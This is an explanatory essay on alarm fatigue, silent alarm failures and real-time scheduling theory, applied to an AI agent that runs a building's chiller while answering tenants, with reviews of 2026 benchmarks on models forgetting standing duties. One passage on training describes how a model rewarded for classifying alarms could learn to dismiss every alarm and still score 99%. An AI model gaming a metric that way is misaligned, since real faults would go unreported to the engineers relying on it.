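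Inside that unit, pumps were pushing liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, though the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the line leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas and was not designed for so much liquid. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began.

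According to HSE's full report, published in 1997, the operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 250 times the acceptable rate under the standards. To recognize the danger, the operators needed to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, but the control panel's graphics gave them no overview of the process. HSE lists the excess of alarms as one of several failures, along with poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and the decision to keep the unit running.

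During an alarm flood, an operator may be working as hard as possible and still miss the alarm that matters. The operator needs fewer alarms, or some way to tell which alarms signal causes and which signal consequences. Retraining operators to take alarms more seriously might be a reasonable response to alarm fatigue, but it would not help with a flood.

### When the alarms stop and nobody knows

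On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Much of the task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, is about FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room operators didn't know their alarms had stopped working.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing a single alarm. New data piled up behind it until the queue overflowed. From then on no alarms reached the operators, and FirstEnergy had not set up a separate alert for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the control system was still collecting valid data, so the operators could have found problems by checking their screens one at a time. They had no reason to do so, because they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

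FirstEnergy's operators even dismissed other people's warnings because they had received no alarms. At 14:27 a major line shared with a neighboring utility tripped and reconnected. The neighbor telephoned five minutes later, but FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and did not follow up. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed one after another when they touched overgrown trees, and each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

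FirstEnergy's computer staff did receive warnings. The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their startup checks showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the control room about the failure, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in again. They learned of the alarm problem from an operator at 15:42, about 25 minutes before power began to fail across the region.

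A watchdog that only checked whether the alarm program was running would have missed the failure, as the computer staff did. It would have had to check that the program was finishing its work, for instance by sending a test alarm every minute and confirming that it reached the operator's desk.

MISO, the organization that coordinated the Midwestern grid, might have caught the problem, but its state estimator was off too. The estimator combines measurements into a model of the whole grid, which a second program uses to predict what would overload if another line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a poor result, and an analyst switched off the trigger that ran it every five minutes so he could investigate. By 13:07 he had corrected the data and run both programs successfully by hand. He then forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

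This was a failure of prospective memory like the Washington controller's, except that the analyst had just seen the tools work. Someone noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator was not running. By then another line had gone out of service without the model being updated, and the estimator could not produce a valid result until 15:41. Both tools were fully automatic again at 16:04, about two minutes before failures began to cascade across the grid.

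The alarm failure mattered because operators could still have acted. The task force's simulations indicate that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the later loss of the line that set off the cascade. But the alarm failure was only one cause, and the task force also blames FirstEnergy's inadequate tree trimming and poor understanding of its own system.

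The San Francisco hospital monitors avoid failing silently by sounding a continuous foghorn tone when interference forces them to stop checking for dangerous heart rhythms. But technical alarms, most of them less serious than this one, made up almost a third of all alarms there, so fatigue could make this warning less effective too.

### Sending the alerts to a language model

A model does not tire, but false alarms would still take up its time. If the chiller agent spends a one-minute step investigating one, a real warning that arrives during that minute has to wait, just as it would if the agent were answering a tenant's message. If the agent got stuck on one alert while others queued, it would fail much as FirstEnergy's software did.

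Each alert also takes up space in the context window. If an alert and its investigation take 500 tokens, the example detector's 87 alarms a day would add more than 40,000 tokens, and the harness would have to summarize the conversation sooner. The summary could omit a standing instruction, even if the agent had correctly dismissed every false alarm.

A model could have an advantage over a person in an alarm flood, because a harness could put all 275 of the Milford Haven alarms into one prompt and the model could read them in seconds. But if the harness passed them on one at a time and the agent took ten seconds on each, it would need 46 minutes to get through 11 minutes of alarms. Even with everything in one prompt, the model would still have to work out the underlying cause, and the false reading from the stuck valve could mislead it too.

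A model might also come to ignore alarms, though for different reasons than a nurse. An engineer could tell it to ignore a faulty sensor, then replace the sensor and forget to withdraw the instruction. Training could have the same effect if a developer rewarded the model for correctly classifying the example detector's alarms as real or false. A model that dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time, and the developer would not notice the problem without counting missed faults separately.

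It could even happen within one conversation. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and a long log of alerts that each end in "no action needed" is a set of such examples. Starting a fresh session for every alert would remove the log, along with anything useful in it. The Philadelphia nurses answered faster if they had already responded to an alarm from the same patient, so some memory of earlier alarms may be worth keeping.

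Another difficulty arises when a model filters the alarms, because the operator then sees only what the model passes on. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose such a filter for security alerts on a submarine. When the crew is busy, the AI would handle more of the minor alerts itself. They recognize that this could lead the crew to approve its decisions without thinking, so they would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make people review a sample. They have not yet tested whether this design improves anyone's decisions.

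The Philadelphia study suggests a test for language models. An experimenter could give an agent the same real fault after 0, 30 or 80 false alarms and compare how often and how quickly it acts. Replacing the false alarms with unrelated messages of the same length would show whether the agent had learned to distrust the alarms or was struggling with a long context. The experimenter could also hold everything else constant, which is impossible on a hospital ward.

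Silent failure may be the hardest of these problems for an agent to notice. If the alert queue stalls, the harness never calls the model, so the agent can't notice that the alerts have stopped. A heartbeat would wake it, but a frozen reading can look like a steady one. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing flat lines at the last valid value, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. An agent reading the chiller pressure could make the same mistake unless it also checked when the sensor had taken the reading.

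## What can scheduling theory guarantee to a background duty?

Even if no sensor or queue fails, a warning may arrive while the agent is busy. Engineers have long studied whether a busy machine will get to such a job in time, because early control computers often ran several pieces of equipment with one processor. Using *scheduling theory*, they can take a list of tasks and a rule for choosing among them and work out whether any task could miss its deadline. The theory's proofs concern computer processors, and neither people nor language models satisfy all of their assumptions. But an AI controller that takes one step at a time has the same basic problem, because it has several jobs and can work on only one at a time.

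### How much work fits

Liu and Layland (1973) laid the foundations of this theory in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*. They were writing about computers that control industrial processes or point an antenna at a spacecraft, and that must produce every answer on time. Three numbers describe a periodic task. The *running time* C is how long the task takes if nothing interrupts it, the *period* T is the time from one request to the next, and the *deadline* D is how soon after the request the task must finish. In Liu and Layland's model D equals T, so a task only has to finish before its next request.

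Dividing C by T gives the share of the processor's time that a task needs, and adding up these shares gives the *utilization*. Tasks cannot all meet their deadlines if the utilization is above 100%, and they can miss them even when it is lower. Suppose each task has a fixed priority and immediately interrupts any lower-priority task. Liu and Layland prove that the best fixed order gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods, and that a task takes longest to finish when it is requested at the same time as all the higher-priority tasks.

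In one of their examples, three tasks have periods of 3, 4 and 5 time units, and the first two tasks need 1 unit each. If all three start together, the first two each run twice in the first 5 units, which leaves 1 unit for the third. If the third task needs exactly 1 unit, the processor is busy only 78.3% of the time in the long run, but if the task needs any more, it will be late.

Liu and Layland showed that any m tasks will always meet their deadlines under the best fixed order if their total utilization is at most m × (2^(1/m) − 1). This bound is about 83% for two tasks and 78% for three, and it falls toward 69% as the number of tasks grows. Many sets of tasks above the bound also meet their deadlines. For example, two tasks can use the whole processor if one period is a multiple of the other. Davis (2013), in *A Review of Fixed Priority and EDF Scheduling*, cites a study in which large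 sets of tasks typically met their deadlines at utilizations up to about 88%.

*Earliest-deadline-first* scheduling does better by always running the job whose deadline is nearest. Liu and Layland prove that it meets every deadline whenever utilization is 100% or less. The third task in their example could then take 2.08 units, about twice as long as before. Davis reports that most commercial real-time operating systems still use fixed priorities because they are simpler and have less overhead.

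When deadlines are shorter than periods, the best fixed order ranks tasks by deadline, which puts a rare but urgent duty near the top. The chiller's pressure warning, for example, might come once a month but leaves only two minutes to act, so ranking tasks by period would be a mistake.

### Why a nearly idle agent can be late

All of these results assume that an urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one at any moment. An ordinary agent cannot be stopped in the middle of a step, so its blocking time has to enter the calculation. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give an equation for fixed priorities that includes it:

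R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

R is the longest time the task can take from when it is ready to run until it finishes. C is its longest running time, and B is its longest blocking time. The sum covers every task j with a higher priority, where Cⱼ is that task's longest running time and Tⱼ is the shortest interval between its requests. The brackets round up, so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can delay the task before the task finishes.

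Since R appears on both sides, one solves the equation by starting with a low guess, putting it into the right-hand side and repeating with each result until the answer stops changing. If the answer passes the deadline first, the task can be late. Audsley and colleagues show why the repetition is necessary with an example in which the lowest-priority of three tasks finishes after 8 time units. If the top task takes 2 units longer, the lowest finishes after 12 units rather than 10, because the middle task has made another request by time 10.

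This example applies the equation to the building's agent with invented numbers. Duty A, reading the chiller pressure, takes 5 seconds and comes up every 60 seconds. Duty B, checking the pumps, takes 20 seconds and comes up every 300 seconds. Each must finish before its next request. A has priority over B and can interrupt it. The agent also answers tenants at the lowest priority, in uninterruptible steps of up to 90 seconds.

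The two duties need 8.3% and 6.7% of the agent's time, or 15% in total. But if A becomes ready just after a chat step has begun, it waits 90 seconds, runs for 5 and finishes after 95, 35 seconds late. B needs 20 seconds and can be blocked for 90, and A can run twice during those 110 seconds, so B finishes after at most 120 seconds, with 180 to spare. A's higher priority lets it run first when the step ends, but doesn't make the step end sooner. Davis notes that scheduling without interruptions is "simply not viable" if one task can run for longer than another task's deadline.

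Capping chat steps at 40 seconds would bring A's worst case down to 45 seconds. The cap could be as high as 55 seconds, because A needs only 5 of its 60. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls this maximum the task's *blocking tolerance* and uses it to choose how long the uninterruptible parts of other tasks may be. A designer has reason not to set the cap much lower than necessary. *EdgePace* (2026), on pausing a language model so that other programs on a small computer can meet their deadlines, points out that more frequent stopping points shorten the delay but can add overhead. For the building's agent, every pause in a reply would require another model call to resume it.

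The 45-second figure counts only one chat step. On a single processor, as *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols* (2019) explains, a lower-priority task can block a job in this way at most once, when the job first becomes ready. That depends on two conditions that an agent's harness could easily break:

- The harness must choose the most urgent waiting job whenever a step ends. If it takes messages in order of arrival, a second tenant's 40-second answer could come before A and push it to 85 seconds.
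- The duty must not pause partway. If A asks a slow sensor for a reading and the harness starts a chat step while it waits, A can be blocked all over again.

The harness also has to detect that a task is waiting. Audsley and colleagues show that a scheduler that checks for new events only at fixed intervals can add up to one interval to the response time. If A were a response to a warning, and the harness checked for warnings every 20 seconds, the 45 seconds would become 65 and A could be late again.

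An agent can sometimes meet more deadlines by waiting, even when it has work it could start. If the pressure readings come up exactly on the minute, the harness could keep the 90-second steps and still get every reading done on time. It would have to start each long reply right after a reading, then hold back the next reply until two more readings were done. Each two-minute cycle would have room for one long reply, two readings and a pump check. This works because the times of the readings are known in advance. A pressure warning can come at any moment, and Davis cites a proof that when tasks arrive unpredictably, no rule for waiting can be best in every case, because the best choice depends on future arrivals.

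### A budget for conversation

Tenants' messages don't have a period, so they are awkward to include in these calculations. The usual solution is a *server*, a budget of processor time that irregular work must draw on. Sprunt, Sha and Lehoczky introduced the *sporadic server* in *Scheduling sporadic and aperiodic events in a hard real-time system*. Work uses up the budget as it runs, and each portion is restored one server period after the work began to use it. In the worst case, the irregular work takes no more processor time from the other tasks than a periodic task would.

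Suppose tenants get 30 seconds in every 60. Their conversations then count as a task with 50% utilization, which brings the total to 65%. This is below the 78% bound for three tasks with fixed priorities and the 100% limit for earliest-deadline-first, so every deadline is met if the harness can preempt the chat. The deadlines are met even if tenants have the highest priority, in which case duty A would finish within 35 seconds and duty B within 55.

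The budget also protects the tenants, because the duties cannot leave them without time. *An Application-Level Implementation of the Sporadic Server* (1991) describes how the mechanism "both limits and guarantees" the time for irregular requests, and shows how to build it inside an application when the operating system does not provide it. A harness is also an application, so its developer could in principle do the same without changing the model.

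The budget makes answers slower. A reply that needs 90 seconds of work would use up the chat's budget in three separate minutes and take about two and a half minutes, even if the agent had nothing else to do. The *constant bandwidth server*, which Abeni and Buttazzo proposed in 1998, avoids much of this unnecessary delay. It gives the chat a deadline as well as a budget and works with earliest-deadline-first scheduling. When the budget runs out, the server refills it at once but moves the chat's deadline one period later. The chat then waits for any duty that is due sooner, but continues if there is none. If no duties were waiting, the 90-second reply would take 90 seconds.

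Neither server's guarantee holds if chat steps can't be interrupted. A 90-second reply that starts with one second of budget left would overrun by 89 seconds, and A would be as late as before. The harness would have to limit each step to the remaining budget.

### A few long answers cause most of the waiting

An operator may also want to know how long a typical job waits. Queueing theory has a formula for this, and it shows that the average length of a conversation is a poor guide. The simplest suitable model is called M/G/1. Jobs arrive at random and independently of one another, their lengths can follow any pattern, and one worker handles them in order without interruption. The average wait before a job starts is

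W = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second, S is the length of a job, and E[S²] is the average of the squared lengths. The share of time the worker is busy, ρ, equals λ times the average job length.

Suppose the building's agent gets one job every 100 seconds on average, and the average job takes 20 seconds, so the agent is busy 20% of the time. If every job takes exactly 20 seconds, E[S²] is 400 and the average wait is 2.5 seconds. If instead 95% of jobs take 10 seconds and the other 5% take 210, the average length and the share of time the agent is busy stay the same, but E[S²] rises to 2,300 and the average wait to 14.4 seconds. The 210-second jobs account for 96% of that 2,300 because squaring gives longer jobs more weight.

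Four jobs in five arrive when the agent is idle and do not wait. The others wait about 72 seconds on average, which is longer than the 60-second deadline, even though the mean wait across all jobs is only 14.4 seconds.

An urgent duty at the front of the queue would still have to wait for the current job to finish. This wait would average 11.5 seconds if the duties themselves added little to the load. Splitting the 210-second jobs into 10-second steps, and letting duties run between steps, would reduce the average wait to one second.

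Real agents vary at least as much as those in this example. *Presage* (2026) tested schedulers for a server running many language-model agents, of which 60% were simple, 30% of medium complexity and 10% complex. How long an agent ran depended on what the model wrote, which tools it used and how often it changed its plan, so the schedulers could not predict which runs would be long, and long runs held up many short ones. With the best of three existing schedulers, jobs took nearly twice as long on average as with an ideal scheduler given every running time in advance.

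That ideal scheduler ran the shortest jobs first, which keeps the average wait low but ignores deadlines. When *EdgePace* tried the same rule on its shared computer, the other programs missed 15.56% of their deadlines.

### Apollo 11

The best-known overload of a control computer happened during the first Moon landing, on July 20, 1969. Don Eyles, who worked on the landing software, explains it in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004). The computer always ran the highest-priority job and suspended the others. Every two seconds it read the accelerometers and started a new copy of a long job called SERVICER, which worked out where the spacecraft was, steered it, set the throttle and updated the displays.

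During the descent, an old, uncorrected fault in the electrical interface to a radar that the crew did not need for landing caused the computer to receive meaningless pulses, up to 6,400 a second for each of two antenna angles. Counting each pulse took 11.7 microseconds, so the maximum rate would have used 15% of the computer's time. Eyles and his colleagues put the actual loss at about 13%.

The programmers had left a margin of spare computing time. It was about 13% once the landing radar had locked on to the surface, and it fell to 10% or less when Buzz Aldrin asked for a display comparing two estimates of altitude. SERVICER could no longer finish in two seconds. Unfinished copies piled up, each holding some of the computer's memory, until a request for more memory failed. The software then raised a 1202 alarm and restarted itself.

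The restart solved the problem at first. The programmers had decided beforehand which work was vital, and only that work resumed after a restart. The computer kept the newest copy of SERVICER and discarded the stale ones, along with Aldrin's display. Without the display, the computer had almost enough time again.

SERVICER, the job that did the guiding, had the lowest priority because it was so long, so it was the first to fall behind. It was saved because the programmers had separately decided what to keep after a restart, not because of its priority. Priority determines which job runs next, and putting a short job ahead of a more important long one can be reasonable as long as there is time for both. When there isn't, the designer needs another rule for what to give up.

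Closer to the surface, restarts still cleared the backlog but no longer helped, because there was no optional work left to drop. The computer had begun to let the crew adjust the landing site, and the essential work alone left a margin of less than 10%. Three more alarms came within about 40 seconds. They ended when Neil Armstrong switched to a partly manual mode that needed less computing.

The alarms also diverted the crew's attention. Armstrong said afterwards that they spent most of that period looking inside the cockpit, clearing alarms and making sure they could continue, when they would normally have been studying the landing site.

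Adler (1998), another of the programmers, recalls in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that the computer kept scheduling jobs to process the false radar data and that these jobs filled the memory. Eyles's somewhat different account is probably better because it explains where the lost time went and why the first alarms came when Aldrin used the display.

### Mars Pathfinder

In 1997 the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander reset itself on the Martian surface. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is an account by the engineer who led the software team. The lander lost no data it had already collected, but it had to postpone the rest of that day's activities until the next day.

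One of its most important tasks distributed data from the instruments and had to finish within each cycle of an eighth of a second. Another task checked this each cycle and reset the computer if the data task was late. A task that handled weather measurements had a much lower priority than either. The weather task and the data task exchanged data using a lock that only one of them could hold at a time.

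The weather task took the lock and was about to release it when several medium-priority tasks interrupted it. The data task then needed the lock but had to wait, because the weather task could not release it while the medium-priority tasks kept it from running. They were therefore delaying a task that should have run before them, a problem engineers call *priority inversion*.

The remedy is *priority inheritance*. When a more important task needs a lock, the task holding it takes on the more important task's priority until it releases the lock. The weather task would then have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and released the lock. The operating system's supplier had left this option off by default to make the software faster. Reeves's team reproduced the fault in the laboratory in less than 18 hours, thanks to logging tools they had deliberately left in the flight software, and then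 sent a correction to Mars.

They had seen the problem before the landing, but set it aside because they could not reproduce it and were concentrating on the entry and landing software. Before launch they had tested the heaviest load they expected, but the data rates from the surface were even higher.

In the response-time equation, the blocking term B includes time spent waiting for a lock. A suitable protocol limits this wait to the time a lower-priority task holds the lock. Without such a protocol, the wait also includes any medium-priority work that arrives, so it has no fixed limit.

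Giving the chiller its own copy of the model would not rule this out. Suppose the copy that talks to tenants has locked the building's settings file to edit it. A third copy, writing a monthly report, takes up all the remaining model capacity, so the tenants' copy cannot finish its edit. The chiller's copy needs the same file to lower the compressor's load, so it has to wait for the monthly report.

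### Receive livelock

Interrupting the agent for every new event can stop all useful work on a busy computer. It worked well in Li and colleagues' cooking simulation, where there were only a few dishes on the stove.

*Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1996) describes busy routers, computers that pass data packets from one network to another. Every arriving packet interrupted the processor, and these interruptions had priority over everything else, including passing the packets on. If packets came fast enough, the router spent all its time accepting them and then threw them away because it had no time to pass them on. Mogul and Ramakrishnan call this *receive livelock*.

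They measured it on a router running a program that screened packets, as a firewall does. Performance got worse above 2,000 packets a second, and at about 6,000 the router forwarded nothing. In another test, a revised router kept forwarding packets at full speed during a flood, so it looked healthy to anyone sending it packets, but an ordinary program on the same machine made no measurable progress.

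Mogul and Ramakrishnan solved this by having an interruption only wake a routine that collected the packets, and by turning off further interruptions until that routine had finished. The routine took a limited number of packets from each source in turn. When the queue for the screening program was three-quarters full, the router stopped accepting packets until the queue had shrunk to a quarter, so it discarded excess packets before doing any work on them. To protect other programs, they capped the share of processor time that packets could use, much like a server's budget.

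An agent could get into the same state. If reading a message and deciding that it can wait takes three seconds, then 20 messages a minute take up all the agent's time, even if it answers none of them. Sorting messages by urgency therefore needs a time budget too.

### What the guarantees depend on

Every guarantee in scheduling theory depends on running times that somebody has to supply. Davis says that the longest running time is difficult to estimate accurately even for ordinary programs, because modern processors use shortcuts that make their speed hard to predict. Liu and Layland describe constant running times and regular requests as perhaps the "most important and least defensible" of their assumptions. They say that without detailed knowledge of how these vary, a designer would have to plan for the longest running time and the shortest interval between requests, which could leave much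 of the processor unused.

A language model can take much longer than usual to complete a duty. Duty A might normally take 5 seconds, but 70 if the model decides to investigate an odd reading. It would then exceed its 60 seconds even if the building had no tenants.

A harness can impose a maximum by cutting the model off after a set time or number of tokens. This works well for the blocking term, because a tenant can tolerate an answer that stops halfway and continues later. It works less well for the duty itself, because if the harness cuts off the pressure check after 5 seconds, the step ends on time but the check may be unfinished.

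One way around the problem is to keep the model out of urgent decisions. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) examines how to schedule computing jobs for self-driving vehicles. It notes that a model call takes seconds, while the scheduler has to choose a job as soon as a processor becomes free. In its design, language-model agents only adjust the scheduler's settings from time to time. A simple, predictable program assigns each job, and it runs at the same speed whether or not the model is available.

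The analysis itself may also be wrong. In 1994 researchers published a method for calculating the longest delays on CAN, the network that connects electronic components in cars. More than 200 later papers cited it, and companies built it into commercial tools. Davis, Burns and Bril refuted it and published a corrected version in *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (2007).

Even correct analysis protects only the priorities it is given. If the building's manager promises tenants an answer within a minute, earliest-deadline-first scheduling will put a question about the parking garage ahead of a chiller warning that leaves two minutes to act. This does no harm if there is time for both. If there isn't, someone must have decided beforehand that the chiller matters more. A fixed rule that puts the chiller first takes almost no time to apply, but it would be wrong if a tenant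 wrote to report smoke. A language model could recognize the report as urgent, but only after the harness has given the model time to read it.

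## Do language models forget standing duties while answering a user?

Even if a harness delivers a warning early enough, the model may still answer the tenant and do nothing about the chiller. Three studies published between March and July 2026 measured how often language models make similar lapses. The models in these studies worked in text, mostly in the role of a chat assistant, and none was running any equipment.

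*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) found earlier signs of the problem. It gave models eleven kinds of memory test, first one at a time and then interleaved in a single long conversation. GPT-4o scored 7.6 out of 11 on the separate tests and 5.6 when each test was spread over 32,000 tokens of mixed conversation. But the tests covered many skills, from recalling jokes to following directions, so the scores are weak evidence about duties in particular.

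### Rules that lapse when a task is added

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) started with 90 prompts that each combined a small writing task with a formatting rule that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Mittal checked whether the responses obeyed the rule, then added a second task to each prompt and checked again. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarize, or one, three or five arithmetic problems. The study used more than 8,000 prompts in total.

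Without a second task, the three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) obeyed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Mittal reports that adding a task reduced compliance by 2% to 21%, but the drops in the main results table range from 1.1 percentage points for Llama with a trivia question to 19.5 for o4-mini with five arithmetic problems. Having to follow a formatting rule also lowered the models' accuracy on a single arithmetic problem by 3 to 11 points.

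Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, and the other two models' by 17. Llama lost 50 points on a rule to write the whole response in JSON, a structured data format. Compliance with rules that forbade something hardly fell, and two of the three models avoided commas as reliably as before. Mittal's explanation is that a ban on commas applies at every token, while a closing phrase comes only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. If that is right, an AI controller is at risk of forgetting its duties, because most of them come due later. But Mittal tested each type of rule with only six prompts, so the figures for single types are rough.

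Many of the failures also have a plausible explanation other than forgetting. Mittal read 187 responses in which the model had done the added task correctly but broken a rule it had obeyed before. In 169 of them, by Mittal's classification, the model had followed the rule in one part of the response and broken it in another. In one case, the user asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath. Many people would have done the same, taking the instruction to apply only to the song. This looks more like a disagreement about what the rule covers than forgetting, but both count as failures in the compliance figures.

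Mittal also tried to improve compliance by putting the rule at the top of the prompt, under a heading in capitals, and ending with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, but these prompts left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do and no song to apply the rule to. A smaller experiment compared prompts that differed only in whether they included the reminder, and most of these contained several rules. The reminder raised average compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model, and compliance fell in some conditions.

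### A cue that arrives with a question

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a background duty. Each test is a conversation that begins with a *constraint*, something the user mentions that will matter later. For example, the user says at 13:30 that some cell samples have to go into the centrifuge in 45 minutes. After several unrelated turns, the user gives the *trigger*, in this case announcing at 14:08 that the math homework is finished and it is time for a late lunch. The model passes if it brings up the samples.

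In the *overloaded* version of the test, the user says exactly the same thing and then asks for a list of five high-protein plant foods. The versions differ only in this competing request, so comparing them is a fairly direct test for diversion. The table shows how often three of the models gave the reminder. The short conversations averaged about 2,500 tokens.

| Model (tested by June 2026) | Short, trigger only | Short, overloaded | 40,000 tokens, trigger only | 40,000 tokens, overloaded |
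|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 51% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 93% | 64% | 62% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 93% | 78% |

A trivial request, such as one for a list of foods, halved GPT-4.1's success rate. GPT-5.2 did much better, but only when it could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, its success rate fell from 90% to 65% in the short conversations. But reasoning takes time, so a controller that relied on it would need longer steps and would respond later to other warnings.

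Long conversations made every model perform worse. In them, the competing request lowered GPT-5.2's score by 14 points, compared with 7 in short conversations. An agent that had been answering tenants all day could easily have 40,000 tokens in its context window.

One group of tests, called attention recovery, is especially close to the controller's situation. The user is halfway through some work, such as a performance review, and stops to ask the model for help with a cousin's math problem. Later the user says that the cousin has understood it and gone to bed, and the model should point out that the review is unfinished. In short conversations, GPT-4.1 did so 96% of the time, but only 23% of the time when the user's last message also contained a request. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it did so 73% of the time without a request and never with one.

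These results probably overstate the danger for a controller, because the users never asked for a reminder, whereas an engineer would tell an agent its duties. Zhang and colleagues tested this difference on GPT-4.1 by adding an explicit request to the constraint. In short tests where another question came with the trigger, the request raised success from 23% to 73% for attention recovery, but only from 35% to 51% for reminders with a time limit, such as the one about the centrifuge. At 40,000 tokens, the model missed two-thirds of the time-limited reminders even with the request.

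There seem to be no TriggerBench scores for models newer than GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that other researchers could not get the tests. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026), a September paper on retrieving personal memories, put off using them until the dataset became public.

### The price of more reminders

A model could pass all of these tests by mentioning every constraint it had been given, so Zhang and colleagues included 289 cases in which the model should not mention the constraint. In some of them, the user had already dealt with the problem, for instance by restoring a security check that had been off during debugging. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the best model at giving reminders, stayed silent in only 44% of these cases, compared with 83% for GPT-4o, which missed most of the overloaded triggers.

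The low score is partly due to the test's instructions, which stated that a reminder is better than letting the user forget. A model that followed this closely would tend to remind people too often. But GPT-4o received the same instructions, so they cannot explain the whole difference.

Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error and increased the other. On a sample of 260 tests, Zhang and colleagues warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms would be heavily penalized, and its correct silences rose from 42% to 55%, but its success on overloaded triggers fell from 92% to 57%. When they told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant", its success on overloaded triggers rose from 19% to 65%, while its correct silences fell from 88% to 53%.

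Which error is worse depends on the duty. An unnecessary check of the chiller pressure uses one model call, so an engineer might accept many of them. Unnecessarily lowering the compressor's load would make the building warmer, and constant false warnings to the engineer would cause the alarm fatigue described earlier. A single instruction to be more or less vigilant therefore doesn't suit an agent with all three kinds of duty.

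### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) required models to carry out duties themselves instead of reminding someone else. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to test prospective memory. A model goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step, it reads a short scene and chooses one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee. It may also perform any of the actions on a menu that mixes real duties with decoys.

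Eighty-one duties count toward the score. Some are due at a set time and others when something happens, and a few come up a day or more after the model first hears of them. Later messages cancel or reschedule some. The model can see the clock and ten other *hidden channels*, including email and a delivery tracker, only by asking for them. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters with the example of an agent told to release an order once an inspection has passed. The agent can remember the instruction and still not know whether the inspection has passed.

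Liu and Gabriel score the week with a measure called Set-F1:

Set-F1 = 2H / (2H + F + M)

H is the number of due duties the model performed, M is the number of due duties it missed, and F is the number of actions it took that were not due. Suppose three duties are due and the model performs one of them along with a decoy. H is 1, F is 1 and M is 2, so the score is 2/5, or 40%. If it had performed two of the duties and nothing else, the score would have been 4/5, or 80%. The benchmark adds up each count over the whole week before dividing. A model that does nothing scores zero, and one that picks everything on the menu scores badly because F is high.

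Liu and Gabriel ran eight models with several kinds of help. The *to-do ledger* was a list of up to five pending duties that the model rewrote at every step. The *optional heartbeat* let the model turn on a regular reminder to check the hidden channels, and the *fixed heartbeats* sent that reminder automatically every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. In the last design, three subagents suggested which channels to check and which duties might be due, and a coordinator made the final choice. The table's counts of wrong actions and channel queries are totals for all eight models.

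| Design (July 2026) | Average Set-F1 | Wrong actions | Channel queries | Duties from an earlier day done on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 199 | 106 | 44.6% |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 118 | 37.5% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 130 | 50.0% |
| Fixed heartbeat, 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 | 32.1% |
| Fixed heartbeat, 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 | 35.7% |
| Coordinator with subagents | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 | 10.7% |

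The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 65.1% as the score of the best agent, which used GPT-5.4. The detailed results show that 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with that design, the highest score in the study, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help.

The results don't establish that the optional heartbeat is the best design, because most of its lead comes from the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the ledger would have the highest average, at 65.0%, followed by the optional heartbeat at 64.1% and no help at 62.6%. Each model went through the same week only once with each design, so differences this small could easily be luck.

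The results for the fixed heartbeats are clearer. With the 30-minute heartbeat, the models performed 60% of the duties that required checking the clock, compared with 46% without it. But they also took more than twice as many wrong actions, and their average score fell. The reminder to check the channels apparently led some models to look for something to do, whether or not anything was due.

Almost all the models did badly on duties that depended on hidden channels other than the clock. The models performed 16% of these duties with the 30-minute heartbeat and 10% with the optional heartbeat. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a duty because it never checked the channel with the library's notices, a failure that better memory for the instruction would not have fixed.

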